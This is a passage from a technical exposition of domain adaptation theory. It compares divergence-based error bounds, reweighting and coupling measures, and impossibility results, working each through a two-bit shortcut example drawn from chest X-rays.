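The choice $\phi(u) = u \log u$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Acuna and colleagues built a discrepancy for a fixed classifier on this basis in 2021. In *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, Wang and Mao (2024) found that the theory takes the absolute value of a difference, but the algorithm derived from it does not. Acuna and colleagues also claimed that the discrepancy with the absolute value never exceeds the f-divergence. Their argument wrongly assumes that if the largest value of a quantity is non-negative, it is also the largest absolute value. For example, the larger of $-3$ and 1 is 1, but the larger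 absolute value is 3.

Wang and Mao drop the absolute value and add a scaling factor $t$. The KL version of their f-domain discrepancy is

$$D_h = \sup_{h' \in \mathcal{H},\; t \in \mathbb{R}} \left\{ t\, \mathbb{E}_{D_T}[L(h, h')] - \log \mathbb{E}_{D_S}\left[e^{t L(h, h')}\right] \right\},$$

and for losses between 0 and 1 that satisfy the triangle inequality it gives

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \sqrt{2 D_h} + \lambda.$$

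When the loss only counts disagreements, the expression in braces at the best $t$ equals the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions with means $\varepsilon_T(h,h')$ and $\varepsilon_S(h,h')$. In the two-bit example, those means are 0.50 and 0.14 for the worst competitor, so $D_h = 0.365$ for both classifiers. The bounds are $0.05 + 0.85 + 0.20 = 1.10$ and 1.15, and because both exceed 1, they don't rule out any error rate.

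Because of the square root, even a divergence as small as 0.0001 adds 1.4 percentage points to the bound. Wang and Mao remove the root by allowing only competitors whose source error is at most some threshold $r$. If $h$ and all the remaining competitors have almost no source error, the bound includes about 0.79 times the divergence instead of a square-root term, so a divergence of 0.0001 adds less than 0.01 percentage points. Estimates from $n$ examples can also converge at a rate near $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is why these are called fast-rate bounds.

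Lowering the threshold can raise $\lambda$, because it also shrinks the class over which $\lambda$ takes its minimum. Suppose we apply the same restriction to the simpler term $d_h$ for the classifier that follows $A$. With a threshold of 5%, that classifier is the only one left, so $d_h$ is 0 but $\lambda$ is 0.55, and the bound is 0.60. At 7.5%, the class also includes the rules "1 if either bit is 1" and "1 if both are", and the bound is $0.05 + 0.18 + 0.375 = 0.605$. At 10%, it also includes $C$, and the bound is 0.61 again. A faster rate doesn't reduce the $d_h$ of 0.36 in that last bound, because it is a property of the two domains and not a sampling error.

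The approach gives modest gains when used as a training method. On Office-Home, a benchmark of 15,500 images in four styles, the best variant reached an average target accuracy of 70.2%, compared with 68.5% for the method of Acuna and colleagues and 46.1% without adaptation. When Wang and Mao put the absolute value back, the measured discrepancy grew very large during training. The benchmark tests changes of visual style, so these results are not evidence about shortcuts.

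### KL divergence and Wasserstein distance

One can avoid $\lambda$ altogether by comparing inputs and labels jointly. Wang and Mao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, prove that for any loss between 0 and 1

$$|\varepsilon_T(h) - \varepsilon_S(h)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(P_T \,\|\, P_S)},$$

where $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the distributions of complete examples $(x, y)$. Neither the triangle inequality nor the hypothesis class plays any part. The result extends to unbounded losses whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

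The KL divergence between the source and target distributions of complete examples is the sum of the divergence between their inputs and the average divergence between their labels given the input. In the two-bit example, these terms are 0.365 and 0.465, or 0.830 in total, so the source and target errors can differ by at most 0.64. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the bound also holds with source and target exchanged. In that direction the divergence is 0.495, so the errors can differ by at most 0.50, which gives bounds of 0.55 and 0.60 on target error.

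With unlabelled target data, one can estimate only the 0.365. For a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, Wang and Mao show that one can drop the label part and add $\lambda$ to the bound instead. This gives $0.05 + 0.43 + 0.20 = 0.68$ for following $A$ and 0.73 for following $C$, slightly worse than the basic bound. The KL divergence of the target from the source is also infinite if the target contains any input that the source cannot produce.

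The Wasserstein distance stays useful in that case. It is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For the patients from the previous section whose ages in days were all even in the source and all odd in the target, the KL divergence is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is one day. If the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between examples (it is $K$-Lipschitz), then

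$$|\varepsilon_T(h) - \varepsilon_S(h)| \le K\, W(P_S, P_T).$$

For the two-bit example, let the distance between two examples be the number of entries among $C$, $A$ and the label in which they differ. The smallest change that turns the source into the target is to flip $A$ in 45% of the examples, so $W = 0.45$. Flipping one entry changes the loss of either classifier by at most 1, so $K = 1$. The bound for following $A$ is $0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50$, which equals its true target error, while the bound for following $C$ is 0.55.

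This bound can rank the classifiers correctly if we choose the distance well. If flipping $A$ counts as a distance of only 0.01, $W$ falls to 0.0045. Flipping $A$ never affects the loss of the classifier that follows $C$, so its $K$ is still 1 and its bound is 0.1045. For the classifier that follows $A$, $K$ rises to 100 and the bound stays at 0.50. This improvement comes entirely from knowing which feature is the shortcut. If we know that only $A$ changes, we can bound $W$ without target labels, because flipping $A$ in every example moves the distribution by at most 0.01.

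### Reweighting the source inputs

Instead of adding a penalty for the change in the inputs, one can try to undo it. Give each source example the weight $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. The average weighted error is then

$$\sum_{x,y} p_S(x)\, p_S(y \mid x)\, \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\, \mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq y] = \sum_{x,y} p_T(x)\, p_S(y \mid x)\, \mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq y].$$

Under covariate shift, $p_S(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid x)$, so weighting the loss on each source example by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ makes the expected source loss exactly equal to the target error. This equality needs no divergence, no $\lambda$ and no target labels. It does require that every input in the target can also occur in the source. Otherwise the weight's denominator is zero for the missing input, and no source example provides information about it.

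In the two-bit example, unlabelled data from both domains give a weight of $0.50/0.86 = 0.58$ where the bits agree and $0.50/0.14 = 3.57$ where they disagree. The source covers all four inputs, so the method appears to apply. The table shows the effect on each combination of right and wrong bits.

| Matches the label | Source | Reweighted source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 85.5% | 49.7% | 45% |
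| Only $C$ | 4.5% | 16.1% | 45% |
| Only $A$ | 9.5% | 33.9% | 5% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 0.3% | 5% |

The classifier that follows $A$ errs in the second and fourth rows, so its reweighted error is about 0.16. The one that follows $C$ errs in the third and fourth rows, and its reweighted error is 0.34. Their true target errors are 0.50 and 0.10. The weights correct how often the bits disagree but don't change how often $A$ is right when they do. In the source, $A$ is right in two thirds of those cases, so giving them more weight increases the shortcut's lead from 5 percentage points to 18.

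If we treat the reweighted data as the source in the basic bound, the divergence falls from 0.36 to 0, but $\lambda$ rises from 0.20 to 0.442 because following $C$ now has a source error of 0.342. The bound for the shortcut classifier is $0.164 + 0 + 0.442 = 0.606$, almost the same as before. A developer who monitored only the divergence would see it fall to zero while the classifier's target error remained 50%.

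Mansour and colleagues instead propose choosing the weights that minimize the discrepancy between the weighted source sample and the target sample. When the input is a single number and each classifier is a cut-off, each source point's weight is the share of target points that lie between it and the next source point. This avoids estimating probability densities, and it works even if no source and target points coincide. But if the inputs on which two classifiers disagree include 20% of the target sample and no source points, no weights can bring the discrepancy below 0.20. With all 16 classifiers on two bits, the best weights are again 0.58 and 3.57, so the method fails in the same way.

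### Measuring both shifts with one coupling

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, return to the approach of Ben-David and colleagues' first bound, which has separate terms for the change in the inputs and the change in the labelling (concept shift). They object that its labelling term, the average of $|f_S(x) - f_T(x)|$, can depend on how the source would label inputs that never occur there. For example, if the target hospital uses a new model of chest drain, the source data do not determine how the source would have labelled an X-ray showing that drain. The bound holds whatever values we choose for $f_S$ on those inputs, but we cannot estimate the term by sampling.

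Their solution is to compare each target input with similar source inputs. A coupling $\gamma$ is a plan that pairs source inputs with target inputs so that each side keeps its own distribution. The covariate shift is the cost of the cheapest plan,

$$S_{\mathrm{cov}} = \min_{\gamma} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\rho(x_S, x_T)] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\gamma \,\|\, D_S \otimes D_T) \right\},$$

where $\rho$ is a distance between inputs and $D_S \otimes D_T$ pairs them at random. With $\beta = 0$, this is the Wasserstein distance. A positive $\beta$ favours plans that spread each input over several partners, and guarantees that the best plan $\gamma^*$ is unique. The concept shift is the average difference between the label distributions of the paired inputs,

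$$S_{\mathrm{cpt}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_S, x_T) \sim \gamma^*}\left[ W\big(P_S(Y \mid x_S),\, P_T(Y \mid x_T)\big) \right].$$

For labels 0 and 1, $W$ is the difference between the two probabilities of a 1. The bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + K_h K'\, S_{\mathrm{cov}} + K\, S_{\mathrm{cpt}},$$

where $K_h$ limits how fast the prediction changes with the input, and $K'$ and $K$ limit how fast the loss changes with the prediction and with the label. The proof pairs the inputs by $\gamma^*$, pairs their labels as cheaply as possible, and adds up the largest change in loss that each pair allows. It needs no hypothesis class and covers regression as well as classification with noisy labels.

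The constants can be large. $K'$ is 100 for cross-entropy, the usual training loss of neural networks, when predicted probabilities lie between 0.01 and 0.99. On continuous inputs, a classifier that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has no finite $K_h$, so the bound applies instead to the smooth score that the classifier thresholds.

In the two-bit example, all the constants are 1 if we use absolute error and measure the distance between inputs by the number of differing bits. With $\beta$ close to zero, the plan moves 36% of the inputs from agreement between $A$ and $C$ to disagreement, so $S_{\mathrm{cov}} \approx 0.36$. Flipping $C$ moves an input as far as flipping $A$, and the plan flips each half the time. That gives $S_{\mathrm{cpt}} \approx 0.31$ and bounds of 0.72 for following $A$ and 0.77 for following $C$. If flipping $C$ counted as a slightly larger distance, the plan would flip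 only $A$, $S_{\mathrm{cpt}}$ would drop to 0.16, and the bounds would drop to 0.57 and 0.62. The measured concept shift therefore depends on the distance function, which the user has to choose.

To estimate $S_{\mathrm{cpt}}$, Chen and Xia compute the best plan for two samples and average the distance between the labels of the paired examples. This requires labelled samples from both the source and the target. Noisy labels also bias the estimate upwards, because two patients with identical inputs can have different diagnoses. If the target in the two-bit example were identical to the source, the true concept shift would be 0, but the estimate would approach 0.07. Chen and Xia prove that the bias vanishes when the input determines the label. Otherwise, it is at most the sum, over the two domains, of the square root of the smallest achievable squared error. They prove that the estimate of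 $S_{\mathrm{cov}}$ converges when $\beta = 0$ and that the estimate of $S_{\mathrm{cpt}}$ converges when $\beta > 0$, so the two guarantees never hold for the same $\beta$.

They tested the bound on ColoredMNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits in which colour serves as a shortcut. The estimated bound followed the test error closely throughout training, both with the ordinary method and with two methods that align the inputs of different domains. On PACS, which has 9,991 images in several styles, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the error.

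These results show that the bound can be informative, but they don't show that developers can use it to anticipate failure before they have target labels. With 1,000 labelled target examples, a developer can measure a given classifier's error directly to within 4.3 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The estimates are more useful for diagnosing why a classifier fails. In a third test, on the heat stability of enzymes, Chen and Xia attribute most of the failure on new enzyme families to concept shift, which suggests that matching the inputs more closely would not have fixed it.

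### Comparing the measures

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* marks most of the bounds it covers, including all those based on the Wasserstein distance, as containing a term that cannot be estimated. The table below lists that term for each measure, with the values for the two-bit example. The true target errors are 0.50 for following $A$ and 0.10 for following $C$.

| Measure | What it needs | What remains unobservable without target labels | Following $A$ / $C$ |
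|---|---|---|---|
| HΔH-divergence, or $d_h$ for a fixed classifier | Error rate as the loss | $\lambda$ | 0.61 / 0.66 |
| Discrepancy distance | Symmetric loss with triangle inequality | Lowest target error in the class, and the classifier that achieves it | 0.60 / 0.74 |
| f-domain discrepancy (KL version) | Loss between 0 and 1 with triangle inequality | $\lambda$ | 1.10 / 1.15 |
| KL divergence of inputs | The same, and a source that covers the target's inputs | $\lambda$ | 0.68 / 0.73 |
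| KL divergence of complete examples (smaller direction) | Loss between 0 and 1, and one domain that covers the other | Divergence between the labels given the input | 0.55 / 0.60 |
| Wasserstein distance of complete examples | Lipschitz loss and a distance between examples | The label part of the distance | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| Input reweighting | Covariate shift, and a source that covers the target's inputs | Whether $p(y \mid x)$ has changed | 0.16 / 0.34 (estimates, not bounds) |
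| Coupling-based shifts | Lipschitz classifier and loss, and a distance between inputs | $S_{\mathrm{cpt}}$ | 0.72 / 0.77 |

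## What unlabelled target data cannot reveal

Every bound in the preceding table contains a quantity that a developer cannot compute without target labels. Better proofs, estimators or learners would not solve this, because two targets can supply exactly the same unlabelled data and still require opposite predictions.

### Two worlds with the same data

In the source of the two-bit example, $C$ matches the label 90% of the time and $A$ matches it 95% of the time. Suppose the developer also has unlimited unlabelled target inputs, in which the four combinations of $C$ and $A$ are equally common. At least two different targets would produce these inputs.

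In the C-world, the target used so far, the label matches $C$ 90% of the time and $A$ is a coin flip. In the A-world, the label matches $A$ 95% of the time and $C$ is a coin flip. The A-world could arise if the new hospital's portable X-ray machines produce films too poor to show the edge of the lung, while its doctors insert drains just as the source hospital's doctors do. By the definition of a shortcut, $A$ is the shortcut in the C-world and $C$ in the A-world.

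The developer can detect some failures from unlabelled data. If the two bits err independently given the label, with error rates $c$ and $a$, they disagree with probability $c(1-a) + a(1-c)$. This equals one half only if $(1-2c)(1-2a) = 0$, that is, if at least one bit is pure noise. So a developer who sees the disagreement rate rise from 14% in the source to 50% in the target can infer that at least one feature has stopped predicting the label, but not which one.

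Now consider any learner. Where the bits agree, their shared value is the likelier label in both worlds, so the learner should predict it. Where they disagree, let $p$ be the probability that the learner follows $C$. Its target errors are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{C-world:}\quad & 0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5\,[0.10\,p + 0.90\,(1-p)] = 0.50 - 0.40\,p,\\
\text{A-world:}\quad & 0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5\,[0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)] = 0.05 + 0.45\,p.
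\end{aligned}
$$

The learner's data have the same distribution in both worlds, so $p$ is the same too. Following $A$ throughout gives an error of 0.50 in the first world and 0.05 in the second, and following $C$ gives 0.10 and 0.50. The larger of the learner's expected errors in the two worlds is smallest when they are equal, which happens at $p = 0.45/0.85 \approx 0.53$, where both are about 0.29. No learner can therefore guarantee an expected error below 0.29 in both worlds, however much source data and unlabelled target data it has. Someone who knew which world they were in could achieve 0.10 in the first or 0.05 in the second.

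A learner that doesn't randomize can come close to this limit by predicting 1 if either bit is 1, which gives an error rate of 30% in the C-world and 27.5% in the A-world.

### Why λ cannot be estimated

The joint error $\lambda$ is 0.20 in the C-world, as before, but 0.10 in the A-world, where a classifier that follows $A$ errs 5% of the time in each domain. An estimator of $\lambda$ that uses only the developer's data has the same distribution of outputs in both worlds, so it cannot converge to the right value in both.

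The uncertainty is much larger if we assume nothing about the target labels. With the same inputs, $\lambda$ can take any value from 0.05 to 0.825. It equals 0.05 if the target label always matches $A$. It reaches 0.825 if the label contradicts the bits whenever they agree, and matches $C$ in 55% of the cases where they disagree. The data fix only the lower end of the range, because $\lambda$ cannot be smaller than the lowest source error in the class. Even an estimate at the midpoint could be wrong by 0.39.

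Acuna and colleagues, whose f-divergence bound appears in the previous section, replaced $\lambda$ with its finite-sample counterpart. Wang and Mao see no clear advantage in this, because computing the sample version still requires target labels. Estimation becomes possible with some target labels, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* cites a 2019 analysis of how to do it consistently.

It is often reasonable to assume that $\lambda$ is small when there is no shortcut. If the divergence is also small, the basic bound guarantees that a classifier with low source error has low target error. $\lambda$ can also be small when there is a shortcut, but knowing this may not be enough to determine which classifier to use. In both worlds $\lambda$ is at most 0.20, and a developer who knew this would still face the limit of 0.29.

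A developer also cannot monitor $\lambda$ during training. Methods that make the two domains look alike can increase it without the developer noticing. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which the training objective of many such methods is at its minimum while the target error is arbitrarily bad.

### The impossibility theorems

The basic bound covers algorithms that Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, calls conservative. These algorithms learn a classifier for the source task and apply it to the target, so the unlabelled target data are used only to analyse the classifier, not to choose it. Ben-David remarks that such guarantees are really answers to the question "When is domain adaptation not needed?"

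In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked whether an algorithm that does use the target data could do without one of the terms in the bound. They examined three assumptions: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence and a small $\lambda$.

| Assumptions | Do they suffice? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small $\lambda$ | Yes, by the basic bound |
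| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
| Covariate shift and small $\lambda$ | No |

Assumptions suffice if some learner, given large enough samples, almost certainly comes close to the lowest target error in the class. Both negative results show that, for every learner and all sample sizes, some labelling rule satisfies the assumptions but makes the learner's target error at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/2.

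The proof for covariate shift and small divergence uses a construction much like the earlier example of age cut-offs. There are 1,000 source patients, all healthy, whose ages in days are even, and 1,000 target patients whose ages in days are odd.

1. The divergence between the two populations is only 0.002, as before.
2. Consider two possible targets, one in which every patient is healthy and one in which every patient is ill. No age occurs in both domains, so in either case a single rule can label the even and the odd ages correctly. Covariate shift holds both times.
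3. The learner receives the same data in both cases, namely healthy patients with even ages and unlabelled patients with odd ages.
4. Whatever classifier the learner produces, each prediction on an odd age is right in one case and wrong in the other. Its two target errors therefore add up to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more.
5. This is true for every pair of samples the learner might draw. In at least one of the two cases, then, the error is 1/2 or more with probability at least 1/2, and we take that case as the true one.

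The missing assumption would have distinguished the two cases, because $\lambda$ is 0 if the target patients are healthy and 0.999 if they are ill. The theorem extends the argument to any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

For covariate shift and small $\lambda$, the construction places the target where the source has little data. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each classifier predicts 1 below its cut-off and 0 above it. The source is spread evenly over the interval, and its labels are 1 except between 0.97 and 0.99, where they are 0. All target inputs lie above 0.99, where only 1% of the source lies. Source and target inputs alternate there without overlapping, so covariate shift holds whether the target labels are all 1 or all 0.

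If the target labels are all 1, a cut-off at 1 misclassifies 2% of the source and none of the target, so $\lambda = 0.02$. If they are all 0, a cut-off at 0.97 misclassifies 1% of the source and none of the target, so $\lambda = 0.01$. The joint error is tiny in both cases, but the learner's two possible target errors again add up to 1. The basic bound gives no false guarantee here because half the divergence is about 0.99.

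The same construction shows that reweighting the source can either lower or raise the target error, and that the learner cannot tell from its data which will happen. Ordinary training picks the cut-off at 0.97, which has the lowest source error. Reweighting towards the target puts nearly all the weight on the source examples above 0.99, whose labels are 1, and so picks the cut-off at 1. If the target labels are 1, reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to 0%, and if they are 0, it raises the error from 0% to 100%.

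The two-bit worlds resemble this second construction, since $\lambda$ is fairly small in both and half the divergence is 0.36. Unlike that construction, they violate covariate shift when the input is only the two bits. Restoring covariate shift would not help. Suppose each film also carries a unique serial number, odd in the source and even in the target, that is unrelated to the diagnosis. Then no input occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds trivially, but the limit is still 0.29.

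Much the same is true of real X-rays, because no two films are identical. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues make this point for any setting in which the possible inputs far outnumber the sampled ones. Hardly any input then appears in both the source and target samples, so the data are consistent with covariate shift whatever labels the target has.

### What unlabelled target data do buy

If inputs did recur, assuming covariate shift would be of some help, because the learner could look up a target input's label in the source. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) studies how much data this takes under very favourable assumptions. Covariate shift holds, and every input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target. The HΔH-divergence is zero. The class contains only two classifiers, "always 1" and "always 0", and one of them makes no errors in the target,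 so a single labelled target example would be enough to identify it.

Without one, the learner needs a great deal of data. Let $N$ be the number of possible inputs, $s$ the number of labelled source examples and $t$ the number of unlabelled target examples. As Ben-David states the result, no learner can guarantee a target error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, for $\epsilon + \delta < 1/2$, if

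$$s + t < \sqrt{(1 - 2(\epsilon + \delta))\,N}.$$

With $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$ and inputs of forty yes-or-no measurements, $N$ is about 1.1 trillion and the learner needs at least 812,000 examples. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, it needs about $10^{118}$.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Let the source be uniform over all $N$ inputs, half of them labelled 1 and half labelled 0 in no recognizable pattern. The target is uniform over one of these halves. Each of the two classifiers errs on 50% of the source, so the source labels alone give no reason to prefer either. A target input helps only if it also occurs in the labelled source sample. As with shared birthdays, such coincidences become likely once the samples reach roughly $\sqrt{N}$. (The result doesn't contradict the basic bound, because $\lambda$ is 0.5 in this case.)

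Suppose the inputs are points in a $d$-dimensional unit cube, and points with different labels are at least $1/L$ apart, so that a learner could generalize from similar inputs instead of waiting for identical ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* gives the corresponding lower bound, with $(L+1)^d$ in place of $N$. With 20 dimensions, $L = 9$ and the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, the learner still needs at least 7.7 billion examples.

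Ben-David and Urner also prove a positive result. In some settings, most of the large sample can be unlabelled target data, and the number of source labels needed grows with the VC dimension much as in ordinary learning. Their algorithm divides the input space into small boxes, discards every source example whose box contains no target example, and trains on the rest. In the case of the two halves, it would discard the source examples from the wrong half, and all the remaining labels would agree.

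A learner can thus use unlabelled target data to find out which source examples matter, and sometimes no amount of source data can replace this information. Suppose three points lie in a row, with the outer two labelled 1 and the middle one labelled 0. A linear classifier must get at least one of them wrong. If the target contains only the middle point and one outer point, the classifier can get the other outer point wrong without any target error. The learner can identify that point from a few unlabelled target inputs, but not from any number of labelled source examples.

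All these benefits depend on covariate shift. In the two-bit example, every input occurs in both domains, so the algorithm with the boxes would discard nothing and still choose the shortcut.

### Are these only worst cases?

The theorems assume a labelling rule chosen to defeat the learner, and such rules might be uncommon in practice. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case analyses overemphasize "hard but rare" cases. They propose instead to average over sources, targets and labelling rules drawn from a known prior distribution. The best learner then predicts the most probable label for each target input, given the prior and the data.

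Even with unlimited data, the average error can be well above zero. In one of their examples, the inputs lie on a line and the label changes from 0 to 1 at an unknown threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The target covers this same range, but the source covers only −2 to −1 and 1 to 2. The best learner errs 25% of the time on average. If the source also covers −1 to −0.5 and 0.5 to 1, the average error falls to about 6%.

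Another of their examples has a best error of zero although the HΔH-divergence is large. The source is a vertical line segment whose upper and lower halves have different labels. The target is a similar segment beside it, shifted up or down by an unknown amount. The learner knows in advance that the label always changes at the segment's midpoint. One source label from anywhere but the midpoint shows which label belongs to each half, and the unlabelled target inputs show where the target's midpoint is. Unlabelled target data are enough here because the learner's prior knowledge ties the labels to the inputs.

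To apply the same approach to the two worlds, let $w$ be the prior probability of the C-world, in which the shortcut $A$ breaks. The average target error is $0.05 + 0.45\,w$ for following $A$ and $0.50 - 0.40\,w$ for following $C$, so following $A$ is better whenever $w$ is below 0.53. If the shortcut breaks in one deployment out of ten, following it gives an average error of 9.5%, but the error is 50% at every hospital where it breaks. Both worlds produce the same source data and unlabelled target data, so no amount of either will change $w$. The developer's conclusion therefore depends entirely on the prior, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge practitioners often can't specify precisely.

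The alternating even and odd ages are contrived, but a shortcut creates the same difficulty without an artificial setup. The difficulty arises when two features both predict the label in the source and one of them stops predicting it in the target. The two-bit example has this structure, and so do chest X-rays in which the collapsed lung and the drain usually appear together.

The objection is right that developers usually know more than the theorems assume. A radiologist knows that patients get a drain because of the diagnosis and that untreated patients don't have one, which makes the C-world far more plausible for a ward of new patients. A developer who knows this could choose $C$ and expect an error of 10%. But the bound is computed from the source labels and the target inputs, which don't contain this medical knowledge.

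### Bounds without λ

Some bounds do not contain $\lambda$ at all. Wang and Mao note that it can be very pessimistic when the relation between inputs and labels changes, and that the cross-domain error can take its place. Let $f_S$ be the rule that predicts the most probable label in the source, and $f_T$ the corresponding rule for the target. The cross-domain error is

$$\min\{\varepsilon_T(f_S),\ \varepsilon_S(f_T)\}.$$

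In the two-bit example, $f_S$ follows $A$, so $\varepsilon_T(f_S)$ is the target error of the shortcut classifier, which is what the developer wanted to bound. Computing the other term, $\varepsilon_S(f_T)$, requires knowing the target's labelling rule.

The gain in tightness is also doubtful. The basic proof still works if we compare $h$ with $f_S$ or $f_T$ instead of $h^*$, provided that the rule belongs to the class. Without label noise, each rule has no error in its own domain, so its combined error is its error in the other domain. This cross-domain error is at least $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ is the smallest combined error in the class. With noisy labels, the proof also adds the rule's error in its own domain. In the C-world this gives $0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20$ for $f_T$, which equals $\lambda$.

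Ben-David and colleagues' first bound, based on the L1 distance, has no $\lambda$ either, but contains the average gap between the two labelling functions. A further option is to multiply instead of add. Ben-David observes that, under covariate shift, if every input is at least $r$ times as probable in the source as in the target, then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \frac{\varepsilon_S(h)}{r}.$$

This bound has no divergence term, and unlabelled data suffice to estimate $r$ when there are few possible inputs. In the two-bit example, the inputs that are rarest in the source each have probability 0.07 there and 0.25 in the target, so $r = 0.28$ and the formula bounds the error of following $A$ at $0.05/0.28 \approx 0.18$. The true error in the C-world is 0.50. The bound fails because the covariate shift assumption is false in that world, which the developer cannot detect from the available data.

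We can repair the bound by comparing the source and target probabilities of complete examples, including their labels. The smallest ratio of source to target probability in the C-world is then 0.10, so the bound for following $A$ is $0.05/0.10 = 0.50$, which equals the true error. But computing that ratio requires target labels.

| Quantity in the bound | C-world | A-world |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error $\lambda$ | 0.20 | 0.10 |
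| Cross-domain error | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average gap between the labelling functions (smaller direction) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Smallest source-to-target ratio, complete examples | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Each of these quantities differs between two cases that produce identical data, so none can be estimated from the data. A bound can replace $\lambda$ with a measured disagreement between classifiers, but it then needs an assumption about how that disagreement relates to the target labels.

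## Computing a bound from samples and for neural networks

Computing the values for the two-bit example required knowing both input distributions exactly and searching all 16 classifiers. A developer with a neural network has only samples, and a class of classifiers far too large to search. A developer who assumes that $\lambda$ is small still needs an upper bound on the divergence.

### Training a classifier to tell the domains apart

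The usual method turns the estimate into an ordinary classification problem. Ben-David and colleagues proved a lemma that links the divergence between two samples to the error of a classifier that tries to tell them apart. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each domain. Label the source inputs 0 and the target inputs 1.
2. Train a classifier from $\mathcal{H}$ to predict these labels. Let $e_S$ be the share of source inputs that it mistakes for target inputs, and $e_T$ the share of target inputs that it mistakes for source inputs.
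3. Compute $\hat{d} = 2\,(1 - e_S - e_T)$.

This domain classifier outputs 1 on a share $1 - e_T$ of the target sample and a share $e_S$ of the source sample. The gap between these shares is $1 - e_S - e_T$, so minimising the sum of the two error rates maximises the gap. The estimate is 0 if the classifier can only guess, because its error rates then add up to 1, and 2 if it never errs.

In the two-bit example, the best domain classifier predicts "target" whenever $C$ and $A$ disagree. It misclassifies 14% of source inputs and 50% of target inputs, which gives $\hat{d} = 2\,(1 - 0.64) = 0.72$. Half of that is 0.36, as before.

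The basic bound is valid only if the divergence value used is at least as large as the true HΔH-divergence, and this estimate tends to be smaller. One reason is that training rarely finds the best domain classifier. An exact search is intractable even for linear classifiers, so developers minimise a smooth substitute for the error. The other reason is that the distance in the lemma, like the one in the 2006 theorem, is based on how often one classifier outputs 1, whereas the proof needs how often two classifiers disagree. If the class contains a constant classifier, the one-classifier distance can't exceed the HΔH-divergence, but it can be much smaller. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound on a lower bound.

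With a shortcut, this can make the computed bound false. Suppose the class contains only the linear classifiers on the two bits. Following $C$ and following $A$ are both linear rules, so half the HΔH-divergence is still 0.36. But "the bits disagree" is not a linear rule. The best linear domain classifier singles out one input, such as $C=1$ and $A=0$, which makes up 7% of the source and 25% of the target, so half the estimate is 0.18. With the correct $\lambda$ of 0.20, the computed bound for following $A$ is $0.05 + 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.43$, which is below the true error of 0.50, and more data would not change this.

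A more flexible domain classifier can represent such disagreements, but a large network can also memorise which input came from which sample. Its error would then be zero and the estimate would be 2, whether or not the domains differ. Measuring $e_S$ and $e_T$ on inputs not used for training prevents this, but the result is again only a lower bound on what the best domain classifier could achieve.

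### How many examples the guarantee needs

Samples also differ from the distributions they come from. To cover this, Ben-David and colleagues add to the basic bound the term

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and the logarithms are natural.

A linear classifier on 1,600 word counts has $d = 1{,}601$. For the term to equal 0.1, the fraction under the root must be $0.025^2 = 0.000625$. This requires $m' \approx 5.12 \text{ million} \times \log(2m')$. The logarithm is about 19, so $m'$ is roughly 98 million unlabelled examples from each domain. With one million, the term is still 0.86.

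Part of this requirement arises because the formula is loose. The constant 4 applies to the whole divergence, but the bound uses only half of it, so a constant of 2 would suffice and reduce the requirement to about 23 million. The formula must also hold for every distribution and every class of the given VC dimension. For all 16 classifiers on two bits, $d = 4$ and the formula gives about 169,000 examples per domain at $\delta = 0.05$. But there are only seven ways to divide four inputs into two groups, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that about 560 examples per domain are enough to measure all seven gaps between the domains to within 0.1.

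No such shortcut through the counting exists for a neural network, whose VC dimension typically grows faster than its number of parameters.

### The product-review experiment

Ben-David and colleagues tried the estimate on Amazon reviews from five product categories: apparel, books, DVDs, electronics, and kitchen and housewares. The task was to distinguish positive reviews (four or five stars) from negative ones (one or two stars). Each domain had 1,600 labelled reviews and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled ones. They represented each review by counts of common words and word pairs, used linear classifiers with $d = 1{,}601$, and kept apparel as the target throughout.

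They could not compute the bound as the theorem states it. They set $\lambda$ to zero, arguing that a single classifier that gives weight to positive and negative words should work for any product. They also left out the sampling term for the divergence because the unlabelled samples were large, but by their formula that term is about 9 for 6,000 reviews.

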